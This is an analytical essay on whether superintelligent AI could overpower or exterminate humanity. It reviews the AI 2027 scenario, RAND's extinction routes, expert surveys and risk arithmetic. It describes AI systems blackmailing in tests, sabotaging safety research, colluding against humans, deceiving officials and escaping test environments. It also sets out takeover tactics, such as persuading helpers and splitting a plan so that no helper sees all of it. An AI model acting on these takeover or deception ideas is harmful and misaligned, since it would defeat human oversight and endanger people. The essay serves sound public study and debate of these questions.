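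Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025) are optimistic in *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*. They have an interest in the answer, because they founded Mechanize, an AI company whose work, critics say, will destroy the world. They point out that millions of people use AI every day, often in situations its training did not cover, and rarely if ever catch it plotting to kill everyone. Yudkowsky and Soares cite blackmail, cheating and flattery as signs that AI has alien drives. Barnett and colleagues reply that these are all rare behaviours, and familiar human ones.

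They also reject the comparison between training and evolution. Evolution can change a brain only through genes, which contain none of what a person learns in life, while training adjusts every connection in an artificial network. On this view, training is more like an upbringing, and developers mostly get what they train for. A child raised in a society that condemns lending money at interest, for example, will probably come to condemn it too.

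Yudkowsky and Soares think a chatbot's friendliness reveals little about its goals, because developers trained it until it sounded friendly. Barnett and colleagues answer that people could equally suspect that a coworker's homemade biscuits are poisoned. They consider such suspicion unreasonable without specific evidence of a plot.

The comparison with a colleague who brings biscuits is weaker than it looks, because developers repeatedly adjust an AI until it behaves well, and nobody has done that to the colleague's brain. But Barnett and colleagues are right to demand consistency. If good behaviour is almost no evidence of an AI's real goals, a few cases of bad behaviour can't prove that those goals are alien, though they do show that training for good behaviour has sometimes failed. Human-like motives would not guarantee safety either, since people with ordinary human desires have become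 tyrants.

Greater ability could make alignment easier or harder. A more capable model would interpret its instructions more accurately and could help researchers find faults in other models. Newer Claude models no longer blackmail anyone in Anthropic's test, which fits the expectation that alignment gets easier, although better training may explain it. But a more capable model could also find more ways around a rule and recognise tests more reliably, which fits the models' tendency to treat situations as possible tests.

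Carlsmith (2025), in *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be?*, takes a position between the two, arguing that an AI with alien motives could still follow instructions safely in the situations that matter. A bank can similarly employ cashiers who don't love banking, as long as they don't steal when the vault is open and nobody is watching. Developers would still have to make the AI safe in situations where it had a real chance to do enormous harm.

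Developers can't safely let an AI become powerful enough to kill everyone just to see what it does. Yudkowsky and Soares therefore argue that any alignment method has to work the first time an AI becomes that powerful. Barnett and colleagues expect a long period in which AI systems can resist control in some circumstances but not in others, as a large company can today. Developers could correct many faults during that period, provided the faults appear before an AI can prevent the correction.

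## Whether greater ability would be enough to overpower humanity

A misaligned AI far more capable than people would still run on chips in a building, and it would depend on people to supply its electricity, repair the cooling system and make replacement chips. To overpower humanity, it would need some way to act on the physical world, enough time to prepare, and either secrecy or human helpers. If it meant to outlast the people it defeated, it would also have to keep power stations and chip factories running without them.

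### Checkpoints on the way to extinction

*The Illusion Of AI's Existential Risk* argues that these needs make extinction very unlikely. Richards, Agüera y Arcas and colleagues, AI researchers at Google and at universities in Montreal, wrote it in response to the 2023 statement on the risk of extinction from AI. They grant that superintelligence may be possible, then identify three ways one species can wipe out another: competing for the same resources, hunting or over-consuming it, or changing the environment. They argue that AI can't currently do any of these to people.

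AI doesn't compete with people for resources, because people provide everything it uses. It could treat them as superfluous only after someone had automated mines, shipping, power plants, chip factories, data centres and the supply chains that connect them. AI can't hunt people, so it would need control of weapons of mass destruction. Its effect on the climate depends on how many data centres people build and how they power them. Richards and colleagues call these stages checkpoints, because people could see the danger growing and step in. They expect full automation to take a long time, since robots improve much more slowly than software. They also think a superintelligence would recognise that it depends on people, much as people depend on plants for oxygen, and would try to preserve them.

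An AI that depended on human labor would have a reason to keep people alive and working, but not to leave them in charge. A dairy farmer depends on cows without letting them run the farm. The AI's reason to keep people alive would also disappear once machines could do the work.

Checkpoints help only if people stop at them. Automating a mine or a port saves money, and each step looks like ordinary progress, so a society could automate most of its economy without deciding to. Weapons are a clearer checkpoint, because a government knows when it gives a machine the authority to fire them. But Rendall and colleagues point to the Soviet "dead hand" system as a precedent for automating nuclear launch decisions. Several governments have recently given assurances that they won't do this, but Rendall and colleagues think it might still appeal to a weaker nuclear power that was losing ground.

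An AI might also manipulate people into building power plants or using weapons on its behalf. Richards and colleagues recommend treating this like phishing emails, with better training and protective software. That could help against suspicious requests from a stranger, but it would help much less if the AI were a trusted adviser that had been right for years.

### RAND's three routes to extinction

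RAND, an American research organisation, studied the physical obstacles in a 2025 report. Michael Vermeer, who led the project, describes it in Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?*. He worked with an engineer and a mathematician, and their hypothesis was that nobody could describe a scenario in which AI was conclusively an extinction threat, because people are too adaptable, numerous and widely spread. They then looked for scenarios that would prove them wrong.

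They asked only whether an AI could kill everyone, not whether it would try. They counted only human extinction, so the collapse of civilisation did not qualify.

| Route | What RAND concluded |
|---|---|
| Nuclear war | Probably not extinction, even if an AI launched all of the world's more than 12,000 warheads. There are too few to hit everyone or contaminate all farmland, and the fires would produce less ash than the meteor that wiped out the dinosaurs. |
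| Engineered disease | A plausible extinction threat, but an AI would also have to reach the communities that isolated themselves. |
| Changes to the climate | Ordinary global warming would not be enough, because some people could move to places that remained habitable. Deliberate, large-scale production of much more powerful greenhouse gases could be enough, if an AI could evade international monitoring. |

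Even a disease that killed 99.99% of people might not cause human extinction. It would leave more than 800,000 alive, and Vermeer thinks a few thousand could eventually rebuild the population.

RAND concluded that it would be very hard, but not impossible, for an AI to cause human extinction. The AI would need to aim for extinction, control the physical systems that create the threat, persuade people to help while hiding what it was doing, and keep operating after society collapsed. Vermeer thinks someone could plausibly build an AI with all four capabilities, perhaps by accident. RAND's conclusion is less reassuring than its hypothesis because it did not rule out two of the three routes to extinction.

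RAND also left out the danger that most concerns Bostrom, an AI that kills people as a side effect, for instance by covering farmland with factories.

### Defeat without killing everyone

The Existential Risk Observatory, a group that works on such dangers, replied in *Yes RAND, AI Could Really Cause Human Extinction* that conquerors seldom need to kill everyone. The Netherlands surrendered in 1940 after Germany's bombing of Rotterdam killed about 1,150 people, roughly one in 8,000 of the Dutch population. The Observatory argues that an AI that had gained control in a similar way could cause extinction later, by any method and at any speed. It also doubts that anyone can list a superintelligence's options in advance, and sees no reason why a superintelligence would limit itself to the three RAND considered.

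The Dutch surrender shows that a conqueror may need to kill very few people, but it doesn't show that a conqueror needs little force. Germany already had an army in the Netherlands and was threatening to bomb other cities. The occupation ended after five years because other countries defeated Germany. Humanity would have no outside allies, but an AI would first need something equivalent to Germany's army.

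A superintelligent AI might get people to act for it by paying or persuading them. According to RAND's report, spreading a disease widely enough would require capable robots, but the Observatory answers that an AI could steal money and hire people instead. Rendall and colleagues suggest that it could talk people out of switching it off, hack important systems to gain bargaining power, or send its own code to a foreign government with a promise of world domination. They cite a 2026 paper by Kobi Hackenburg and colleagues that found AI systems more persuasive than expert humans. But changing someone's opinion is much easier than winning a general's loyalty, so this finding is only weak evidence that an AI could recruit an army.

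Relying on human help would also make an AI's plan harder to keep secret, since anyone who understands the plan might report it. An AI could reduce this risk by dividing up the work so that each helper knows only their part. For example, a builder can put up a warehouse without knowing what the customer will store there.

### The race ending of "AI 2027"

The best-known story of an AI takeover, *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and colleagues, 2025), involves very little force until the end. In it, a fictional American company, OpenBrain, finds signs that its most advanced system, Agent-4, is sabotaging safety research. With a Chinese competitor only two months behind, a committee of company and government representatives votes 6–4 to keep using Agent-4, which then designs a more capable successor, Agent-5, to protect Agent-4's interests.

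In the "race" ending of *AI 2027*, Agent-5 becomes a trusted adviser to most senior American officials within a few months. It warns the armed forces that China is using AI to build terrifying weapons, while China's AI gives the same warning in Beijing. Both governments put AI in charge of weapons and of special industrial zones, where it tells human workers how to build its factories. By the end of 2028, the zones produce a million robots a month. In 2029, the two AIs arrange a peace agreement that is secretly a deal between themselves, and the system that replaces them kills everyone in 2030. In the alternative "slowdown" ending, an oversight committee votes 6–4 to slow down, and the AI company OpenBrain shuts down Agent-4, the predecessor of Agent-5.

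The race ending assumes that:

- During 2027, AI goes from doing most of a research engineer's job to surpassing people at everything.
- Agent-4 is misaligned, and further training only hides the problem.
- Leaders see the warning signs but carry on because they fear a rival.
- Agent-4 can control its successor's goals, although people failed to control Agent-4's.
- Officials and commanders give AI real authority and never take it back.
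- The American and Chinese AIs cooperate against people instead of exposing each other.
- Robots can build an economy that doesn't need people within about two years.
- The AI then chooses to kill people instead of leaving them alive.

Lifland discussed several of these assumptions in a podcast interview, AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026). The team had a numerical model of how fast AI would improve, but no comparable model of alignment. He said they made the AI misaligned probably because that was "the median view of our team going in". The story therefore shows what misalignment could lead to, but it isn't evidence that misalignment will occur.

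He thinks Agent-4 could give its successor the goals it wants because it would put perhaps a thousand times as much thought into the problem as people had. It might also be easier for an AI to pass on goals it already has than for people to instil new ones.

Agent-4 never escapes from OpenBrain. Lifland explains that leading companies own most of the advanced chips, so an escaped AI would probably fall behind the AIs that stayed inside. People might also notice the escape and unite against it. An AI that stayed could gain control of the company and then the government, as in the takeover Cotra describes. This is a strong reply to the claim that people are protected by AI's dependence on them, because the AI's owners would keep it supplied while it gained power.

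"AI 2027" gave OpenBrain a clear lead over other American companies, but Lifland now expects a closer race. Several strong companies might keep one another in check and use their own AIs to watch for rogue ones. But the companies might also trust each other too little to slow down.

The robots are the most doubtful physical assumption. The world's car factories make roughly seven million vehicles a month, so making a million robots is not impossible, but the car industry took about a century to reach that size. The assumption is that a superintelligence would design far better factories and that trillions of dollars of investment would pay for them.

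Even so, Agent-5's successor in *AI 2027* waits until 2030 to attack, mainly because it wants to be certain that it can manage without people. The scenario therefore includes the full automation that Richards and colleagues say extinction would require. The two accounts differ on whether people would step in before that automation was complete.

### The changing dates and Pinker's criticism

Kokotajlo and Lifland, who co-wrote "AI 2027", have moved their forecasts later and then earlier again. AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* gives the dates by which they thought AGI had an even chance of arriving. They define AGI as AI that at least matches top experts at virtually all intellectual work. Their later updates use other milestones, so the rows below do not form a single series.

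| Date of forecast | Milestone | Forecast |
|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | AGI | Even chance by 2028 (Kokotajlo) or 2031 (Lifland) |
| January 2026 | AGI | Even chance by December 2030 (Kokotajlo) or January 2035 (Lifland) |
| April 2026 | A company would sooner lose all its human programmers than stop using AI to write code | Even chance by mid-2028 (Kokotajlo), instead of late 2029 |
| November 2026 | A company would sooner rely only on AI researchers than only on the best human ones | Likely during 2027 (all the forecasters) |

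The April 2026 forecast comes from AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026). In August, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) estimated that AI was advancing at about 70–90% of the pace in the scenario. It also listed some incorrect predictions, including that China would merge its AI projects in mid-2026, which apparently had not happened.

The forecasts changed sharply in November. METR had estimated that Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as in the past, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times, and guessed that AI caused about 80% of the acceleration. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, calculated that this would put the speed-up from AI five months ahead of the scenario. They published quickly and warned that their modelling may contain errors. Their forecast also assumes that nobody deliberately slows AI down much. Google DeepMind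 had reported in October that its own research had not accelerated significantly.

All these dates concern how quickly AI becomes capable, not whether it would be misaligned or whether governments would give it weapons. An early date would matter to those questions mainly because people would have less time to act at each checkpoint.

Pinker quotes the extermination scene at the start of his November reply to Alexander, under the heading "Really? Really?" He points out that 2027, the authors' most likely year, was then only about six weeks away, and that Alexander's estimate of the risk, between one in five and one in three, implies that human extinction is more likely than Marco Rubio winning the Republican nomination in 2028.

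The comparison shows how extreme Alexander's estimate is, but the two predictions are very different. The nomination has a date, while Alexander has given none for extinction. His estimate also covers every way AI could wipe out humanity, not just the one in "AI 2027". In that scenario, the AI becomes superintelligent in 2027 and kills humanity in 2030.

Pinker's older complaint about long chains of doubtful assumptions applies well to the scenario as a whole, because all eight assumptions must hold for it to come true as written. But the scene he quotes depends on the last assumption, that the AI chooses to kill people. According to the scenario, humanity lost its last plausible chance of staying in control more than two years before that scene.

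### Ants, gorillas and rats

People who fear superintelligence often compare its power over humanity with humanity's power over other animals. Rendall and colleagues quote Stephen Hawking's version, in which someone building a hydroelectric plant floods an anthill despite having nothing against ants. They add that people could not control a superintelligence determined to resist, just as gorillas could not control people.

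Richards and colleagues answer that species don't form a ladder with the most intelligent at the top. They know of no species except humans that has driven a less intelligent one to extinction, but less intelligent species have wiped out more intelligent ones. For example, the spread of plants in the Late Devonian, about 370 million years ago, changed the atmosphere, which may have helped to kill off three quarters of all species.

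The plants show that a mass extinction doesn't require superior intelligence. But they are a poor argument for feeling safe, because they did the damage without hostility, as a side effect of growing, which is the kind of harm Hawking described.

Humanity's record with less capable species is mixed. People have tried for centuries to exterminate rats and have mostly failed, because rats are numerous, adaptable and widespread, the same qualities that RAND thinks would protect people. Gorillas are far rarer and survive partly because people choose to protect them. Neither species has any say in what people build. These examples are better evidence that a less capable species can lose control of its future than that it will die out.

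Humans' power over gorillas doesn't show that a superintelligent AI would be likely to overpower people, because gorillas didn't design humans, supply their food or have a switch that turned them off. Rendall and colleagues also compare people controlling a superintelligence to small children controlling an adult, but small children often get what they need because their parents care about them. The comparison is frightening only if the AI doesn't care about people, so it depends on a separate argument that the AI would be misaligned.

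Some defences might also work against a much more intelligent attacker. The political scientist James Fearon argues that countries could protect their nuclear forces with countermeasures that even a superintelligence would struggle to overcome. Rendall and colleagues reply that people speculating about this may be like gorillas wondering how humans might defeat them. If so, nobody can confidently predict whether the defences would hold.

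### Extinction, lost control and recoverable disaster

Extinction and permanent loss of control are both existential catastrophes, but an AI would need different capabilities to cause them. To kill everyone, it would have to reach isolated survivors and keep working after the economy collapsed, whereas it could stay in control while leaving people alive to run the power stations. RAND's requirement that an AI manage without people is therefore a much smaller obstacle to a takeover than to extinction.

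Lifland puts the chance that a misaligned AI would kill everyone at less than 50%, though many of his co-authors were close to 50% when they wrote the scenario. He thinks a superintelligence would need few resources to keep people alive, perhaps by moving them to Antarctica while it used the rest of the planet. Humanity would then survive but lose its future. Kulveit and colleagues argue that humanity could also lose control gradually, without any attack.

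The hardest thing to show about an AI takeover is that it would be permanent. To stay in power, an AI would have to prevent every attempt to remove it, replace its machines as they wore out, and avoid being overthrown by another AI. History can't show whether this is possible, because every human conqueror has eventually died or lost power.

An AI would need much less ability to cause a large disaster from which humanity could recover. According to the Observatory, RAND's report takes seriously the danger that an AI might deceive the people who can order a nuclear launch, or gain unauthorised control of the weapons. RAND does not count the result as extinction, but a nuclear war could still kill a large part of humanity. Richards and colleagues agree that AI could contribute to millions of deaths, and think flawed systems of limited intelligence are more likely to do so than a superintelligence.

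An AI could also try to take over and fail. If it released a disease but couldn't reach isolated communities, or shut down power grids but couldn't keep control of them, humanity would survive and might recover, though millions of people could die first.

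## When an uncertain danger deserves to be taken seriously

No superintelligence has ever existed, so nobody can use past cases to estimate how likely one is to overpower humanity. Governments have to rely on the judgement of people who know AI well, and those people disagree about how likely a catastrophe is and whether anyone should put a number on it.

### What informed people believe

The research group AI Impacts has surveyed AI researchers four times since 2016. In the 2024 survey that Alexander cites, more than half of the 1,580 researchers put the chance of an existential catastrophe at 10% or higher. In the 2023 survey of 2,778 researchers, Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024) found that between 38% and 51% put it at 10% or higher, depending on the wording of the question. The median answer to the most general version of that question was 5%, but the mean was 16.2% because a minority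 gave much higher figures.

Well-known people often give higher estimates. Some of those below come from Alexander and others from Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026).

| Person | Estimate | What the estimate covers |
|---|---|---|
| Scott Alexander | 20–33% | AI wipes out humanity |
| Evan Hubinger | Over 10% | Human extinction within the next decade |
| Geoffrey Hinton | 10–20% | AI causes human extinction |
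| Dario Amodei | 25% | Things go "really, really badly" |
| Paul Christiano, a safety researcher now on OpenAI's board | 50% | "Doom" shortly after AI reaches the human level |
| Daniel Kokotajlo | About 80% | AI kills everyone |

Averaging these numbers would make no sense because they concern different events. Hubinger's estimate has a deadline, Christiano's assumes that human-level AI has arrived, and Amodei's could include disasters that most people survive. Hubinger also thinks that "the risk from present models is low", according to the news site Common Dreams, so his estimate is about systems that don't exist yet. Lists like this also over-represent people who give striking numbers, and they seldom include LeCun, who says he isn't worried.

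Experts disagree about dates too. *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*, published by the Forecasting Research Institute in June 2026, reports forecasts collected in April and May of when AI would outperform professionals at the 90th percentile in every mainly non-physical occupation. Assuming this happens this century, the median expert said 2050 and the median superforecaster 2047. The milestone is demanding because a single occupation in which AI fell short would delay it.

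### Who answers, and which question

People who choose to attend a talk about extinction are not typical. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) describes a Harvard event whose audience answered almost the same question as the AI researchers. Even before the event, the audience's median answer was in the 40–60% range, compared with the researchers' 5%.

AI Impacts tried to avoid this problem by writing to about 20,000 researchers who had published at leading venues, paying them to take part, and describing the subject only as "the future of AI progress". About 15% replied. According to AI Impacts' *FAQ*, the median was also 5% among researchers who had thought little or very little about the social effects of smarter-than-human machines, so people already worried about AI did not produce that result.

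Some sceptics still stayed away. The computer scientist Thomas Dietterich declined to take part because he thought the framing promoted the existential-risk view, according to Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*. As a rough check, suppose a tenth of those who didn't reply in 2023 stayed away because they think the risk is zero, and the rest would have answered like the people who did reply. The median for everyone invited would still be 5%, which is the answer at about the 45th percentile of the actual replies.

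Wording is a more serious problem. AI Impacts randomly assigned researchers different versions of the extinction question. Those asked about people's inability to control AI gave a median of 10%, while those asked about AI advances in general gave 5%. The general question includes loss of control, so its median should have been at least as high. This is the same mistake people made about the Californian earthquake and the flood.

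Questions about dates produce even larger inconsistencies. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review of forecasting methods, notes that respondents to the 2023 survey gave machines an even chance of matching people at every task by 2047. When asked about automating every occupation, they put the even chance about 69 years later, although an occupation is largely a collection of tasks.

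AI Impacts also discusses an experiment in which one group saw examples of rare events, such as a 1-in-300,000 chance of death by lightning, and then had to estimate the risk of extinction in the form "1 in X". Their estimates were nearly a million times lower than those of people who gave percentages. AI Impacts replies that researchers have seen this effect only once, and that someone who meant 0.0001% would be more likely to write 0% or 1% than 5%.

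People can also change a figure's meaning when they repeat it. In 2025 the Forecasting Research Institute asked its expert panel what share of the panel would eventually say that AI progress by 2030 had been "rapid". The average guess was 23%. The institute first reported this as the probability of rapid progress, and Wladawsky-Berger (2025) then wrote that experts saw a 23% chance of it. The institute's *Introducing LEAP* now has the corrected wording.

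A survey that doesn't ask for probabilities gives a very different impression. In mid-2024, O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues asked AI researchers, "What one thing most worries you about AI?" (*What are AI researchers worried about?*, 2026). Of the 3,718 who answered, 11% named malicious use, 9% misinformation and about 3% existential risk. Karanam, a member of the team, adds in *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?* that a slightly larger group worried about alignment and control. At most about 10% named existential risk, alignment, advanced AI or disempowerment, and that total assumes nobody named more than one of them.

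The two surveys are compatible because a researcher can put the chance of extinction at 10% and still worry more about misinformation, which is already happening. Similarly, few homeowners would name fire as their biggest worry, but most insure against it. O'Donovan and colleagues found that most AI researchers are not preoccupied with extinction, which doesn't mean that they think it impossible. Their survey also had a low response rate, and the answers they analysed came from only about 4% of the people they invited.

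The AI Impacts figures are also ambiguous because the question combines extinction with permanent disempowerment, and some researchers wrote that they had disempowerment in mind. A headline about a 5% chance of extinction therefore probably overstates how likely researchers think extinction is.

### Moods with decimal points

Pinker calls such probabilities "moods with decimal points". Narayanan and Kapoor made the case against them in a 2024 essay, *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*. An insurer can estimate the chance of a car crash by counting earlier crashes, and an astronomer can calculate an asteroid's path from the laws of motion. Extinction by AI has no earlier cases to count and no accepted theory to calculate from, so any estimate rests on personal judgement. Stating that judgement as a number may make it look more precise, but does not make it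 better founded. Narayanan and Kapoor add that a government should not restrict people's freedom based on guesses that reasonable people can reject.

AI experts and skilled forecasters disagree widely about how likely AI is to cause human extinction. In a 2022 tournament run by the Forecasting Research Institute, the median AI expert gave a 3% chance that it would happen by 2100, and the median superforecaster gave 0.38%. Months of argument did little to narrow the gap.

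Axios observes that people inside an AI company may use "a 10% chance of doom" as shorthand for enormous uncertainty. The public hears it as a safety warning. If Boeing's head of safety gave one-in-ten odds that the next generation of aircraft would end in catastrophe, nobody would board. But Boeing could base its estimate on test results and millions of earlier flights, while Hubinger has no comparable data.

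Policymakers have to decide how to respond to a danger even if they decline to estimate its probability. AI Impacts argues that policy decisions are already bets on guesses about the future, whether or not anyone writes the guesses down. Someone who goes out without an umbrella has judged that rain is too unlikely to justify carrying one. Similarly, a government that lets companies build ever more capable AI without restrictions is acting as if the danger is small or the restrictions wouldn't help.

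This reply shows that people can't avoid making a judgement, but not that their judgements are accurate. A decision also reveals much less than a stated probability. The person without the umbrella may think the chance of rain is 2% or 20%, or may not mind getting wet. Narayanan and Kapoor can therefore accept that every policy involves a guess and still prefer policies that would work reasonably well whichever guess is right.

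### How well people have predicted AI

Forecasters do have a record on AI's abilities. In October 2026 the writer Benjamin Todd scored 18 months of predictions in *AI wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*. Superforecasters and the public did worst. AI experts did better but were still too cautious, and company leaders were slightly too optimistic. Superforecasters had expected the combined annual revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic to reach $90 billion by the end of 2026, but by Todd's count it passed $100 billion in July. Todd was more optimistic than most, but he too had guessed low on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems. He predicted that AI would score 32% by the end of the year, and the best score was 94% by September.

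The Forecasting Research Institute's panel made a similar mistake in 2025, when it forecast whether AI would solve a Millennium Prize problem, or substantially help to solve one, by 2040. The least optimistic quarter of the panel gave this a 30% chance and the most optimistic quarter gave it 81%, according to Wladawsky-Berger, but it happened in 2026.

This record is a good reason to distrust confident claims that superintelligence is many decades away. It is much weaker evidence about the risk of extinction, which also depends on whether AI is misaligned and whether people can stop it. Even if company leaders are the best judges of how fast their products will improve, they could be poor judges of whether those products are safe.

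Forecasters also learn from feedback, but they get almost none on forecasts of extinction. Suppose someone thinks the true chance of extinction this decade is equally likely to be 1% or 10%. If humanity survives, their confidence in the 1% figure should rise only from 50% to about 52%, because survival was very likely either way. If humanity doesn't survive, nobody will be left to check the forecast. Forecasts of smaller events, such as how often agents will break out of test environments next year, would give people a track record on more closely related questions.

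### A small chance of a very large loss

The usual way to compare risks is to multiply the size of the loss by its probability. If there is a 1% chance that AI will kill all 8 billion people, the expected loss is 80 million lives, roughly the number who died in the Second World War. A $10 billion safety programme that cut the chance from 1% to 0.9% would save 8 million lives on average, at $1,250 each. American regulators often accept safety rules that cost around $10 million for each life saved, so by that standard the programme would be well worth the money.

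A $10 billion programme would still justify its cost if it lowered the chance of extinction by just one in 8 million. At $10 million a life, it has to save 1,000 lives, which is what that reduction would save on average in a population of 8 billion. Pinker would surely grant a reduction that small, so the argument over probabilities seems almost irrelevant.

But if a one-in-8-million improvement is enough, almost any story about the end of the world can justify spending $10 billion. Yudkowsky named the extreme version of this problem Pascal's mugging in 2007, after the philosopher Blaise Pascal, who argued that even a small chance of infinite happiness made it worth believing in God. In it, an unarmed stranger asks for someone's wallet and promises to use magic powers to save a thousand lives in return. If the victim thinks the chance of this is one in a trillion, the stranger can promise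 to save a thousand trillion lives instead. A victim who decides by multiplying the number of lives by the probability of saving them will eventually hand over the wallet.

Something similar can happen in arguments about AI when people count future generations. Bostrom has estimated that at least 10¹⁶ people could live on Earth in the future. If extinction would prevent all those lives, lowering its chance by one in a trillion is worth 10,000 lives. Nobody can tell whether a policy has an effect that small, or even whether it raises or lowers the chance of extinction.

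The same arithmetic can support the opposite policy. About 60 million people die each year. If advanced AI could prevent half of those deaths, delaying it by a year would mean 30 million more deaths. A delay that cut the chance of extinction from 1% to 0.9% would save only 8 million lives on average, so it would do more harm than good. If the delay cut the chance to 0.5%, it would save 40 million on average, more than the 30 million lost. Whether a delay is justified therefore depends on how many deaths AI could prevent and how much the delay would reduce the risk, and nobody knows either number.

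People who fear superintelligence usually reply that their argument is not a Pascal's mugging, because they put the chance at 5% or 10%, not one in a trillion. They are right that a 5% chance of extinction would deserve a great deal of effort. But multiplying the loss by 5% gives the same result whether the 5% was guessed or measured. Bareis, Ackerl and Heil (2026), who reviewed 81 academic papers on existential risk from AI, similarly say that loss times probability is hard to apply to scenarios that researchers can neither prove nor disprove. People who make this argument therefore have to show that the danger has some basis in evidence before they multiply.

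### The bomb and the atmosphere

During the Second World War, physicists working on the atomic bomb asked whether an explosion might set fire to the air. The danger was speculative, but they were able to calculate it. In his talk on Idle Words, Cegłowski explains why the worry was reasonable. Nitrogen makes up most of the atmosphere, and two nitrogen nuclei that collide hard enough can fuse and release a lot of energy. If that energy made more nuclei fuse, the reaction could spread around the planet.

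The fire would spread only if the burning air gained energy from fusion faster than it lost energy, mainly as radiation. The physicists estimated both rates and found that the losses were greater, so the fire would go out. They judged the margin large enough to go ahead. As Cegłowski notes, they could trust the result because the laws of nuclear reactions were fairly simple and well understood.

Nobody has an equivalent calculation for superintelligence, one that would take a model's size and training and give the chance that it will turn on people, or a safety margin to compare with that chance. Researchers can measure how often today's models blackmail a fictional executive, but they don't know how to work out from this what a far more capable model would do. So nobody has shown that superintelligence is dangerous, or ruled out the danger as the physicists did with the bomb.

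Predictions can be wrong even when the physics is well understood. In 1954 American scientists tested a hydrogen bomb called Castle Bravo and expected an explosion equivalent to about 6 million tons of TNT. They had assumed that one form of lithium in the bomb would contribute almost nothing, but it contributed a great deal, and the explosion was about two and a half times as large as predicted. A calculation about AI would probably involve many more assumptions.

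### Tests for a danger that nobody can calculate

Even when a risk can't be calculated, people can still separate serious warnings from idle ones. A serious warning should explain how the harm would happen. Many people feared that the world would end in December 2012, when a cycle of the Maya calendar finished, but they could not explain how the end of a cycle would harm anyone. Bostrom, Omohundro and Carlsmith describe step by step how AI could cause harm, and critics can challenge each step.

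Bareis and colleagues found that many papers define a dangerous AI as one that has become conscious or aware of its own mortality, without explaining how this would happen or how anyone could detect it. This is a fair criticism of those papers, but it doesn't affect Omohundro's argument, because his chess-playing robot doesn't have to be conscious to resist being switched off.

A serious danger should also produce visible signs before it is too late. If agents tend to seek access and resources that nobody meant them to have, this should show up in small ways first, and it did in July 2026. But anyone who treats every escape as proof of danger, and every well-behaved model as one that is hiding its aims, has stopped learning from evidence. It would be fairer to say in advance what would be reassuring, such as several generations of more capable agents that rarely exceed their permissions even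 when they have a good chance of getting away with it.

Expert disagreement is more informative when people can find out what causes it. *Why They Disagree* (Koçak, Puranam and Truong, 2026) used AI models to break down the arguments of guests on Lex Fridman's interview podcast, comparing 87 optimistic conclusions about existential risk with 106 pessimistic ones. The two sides seldom disagreed about present facts. For example, LeCun and the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy agree about the current state of AI and the unacceptability of extinction, but disagree about how quickly AI will improve and whether people could recover from its failures.

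That is fairly good news, because evidence can change people's minds about forecasts and causes more easily than about values. Koçak and colleagues also found that pessimistic conclusions relied on an average of 5.85 premises, compared with 5.47 for optimistic ones, which gives a little support to Pinker's complaint about long chains of reasoning. They studied only one podcast and did not judge whether the arguments were sound.

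Finally, some precautions are worth taking even if the danger is imaginary. OpenAI would have good reason to monitor its agents properly and test them securely even if superintelligence were impossible. Preparing to slow down is another fairly modest precaution. In *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), 1,386 employees of leading AI companies asked the American government to support an international effort to develop the tools for slowing automated AI research. They wanted the option to slow down, not an immediate slowdown.

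Precautions with serious drawbacks need stronger evidence. An international ban on large training runs could delay medicines and would require governments to inspect data centres around the world. Someone may accept these drawbacks if they put the chance of extinction at 10%, but not if they put it at 0.1%. The dispute over probabilities matters much more for measures like this than for monitoring agents or investigating accidents.

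### Whether superintelligence distracts from present harms

Focusing on hypothetical dangers can also draw attention away from present ones. In *How Hype Over AI Superintelligence Could Lead Policy Astray*, published by the Carnegie Endowment, an American think tank, O'Shaughnessy (2023) wrote that politicians could in theory deal with both, but that limited time and money often force them to choose. He gave two examples from that year. The White House negotiated voluntary commitments with AI companies that applied only to models more powerful than any then available. When Altman testified to Congress, he proposed licences for future systems and largely avoided questions about privacy and copyright.

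O'Shaughnessy also worried about who takes part in decisions. If governments treat AI as a matter of national security, they discuss it in places such as the National Security Council, where civil rights groups and poorer countries have little influence. He warned that requiring a licence before training an AI model could protect large companies from smaller competitors.

These examples show that company leaders can use talk of the future to avoid awkward questions about the present. But Congress might not have passed a general privacy law even if nobody had mentioned superintelligence, since American politicians had failed to agree on one for years before ChatGPT appeared.

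Experiments on public opinion have found no sign that warnings of an AI catastrophe distract people from AI's present harms. In *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (2025), Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi, political scientists at the University of Zurich, report three online experiments with 10,800 people in the United States and Britain. Some participants read headlines about AI causing a catastrophe, and others read about its present harms or its benefits. The catastrophic headlines made people more worried about catastrophe but no less worried about bias, misinformation or lost jobs, and these present harms remained their greater concern.

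AI researchers also seem able to hold both worries. In the 2023 survey by Grace and colleagues, more than half thought that each of six AI dangers, including misinformation, inequality and authoritarian control, deserved substantial or extreme concern. O'Donovan and colleagues found that researchers and the British public agreed that the three most common negative effects of AI were disinformation, the use of people's data without consent, and cybercrime.

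People can worry about two problems at once more easily than a regulator can work on both. An inspector who spends an afternoon checking a recruitment program for bias can't use that time to test whether an unreleased model tries to escape. The experiments by Hoes and Gilardi don't measure this competition for regulators' time, and O'Shaughnessy's two examples are too few to show how often it happens. The conflict is smallest when one measure addresses both problems. For example, a rule requiring companies to report serious accidents would cover both a chatbot that gave dangerous medical advice and an agent that broke into another company's servers.
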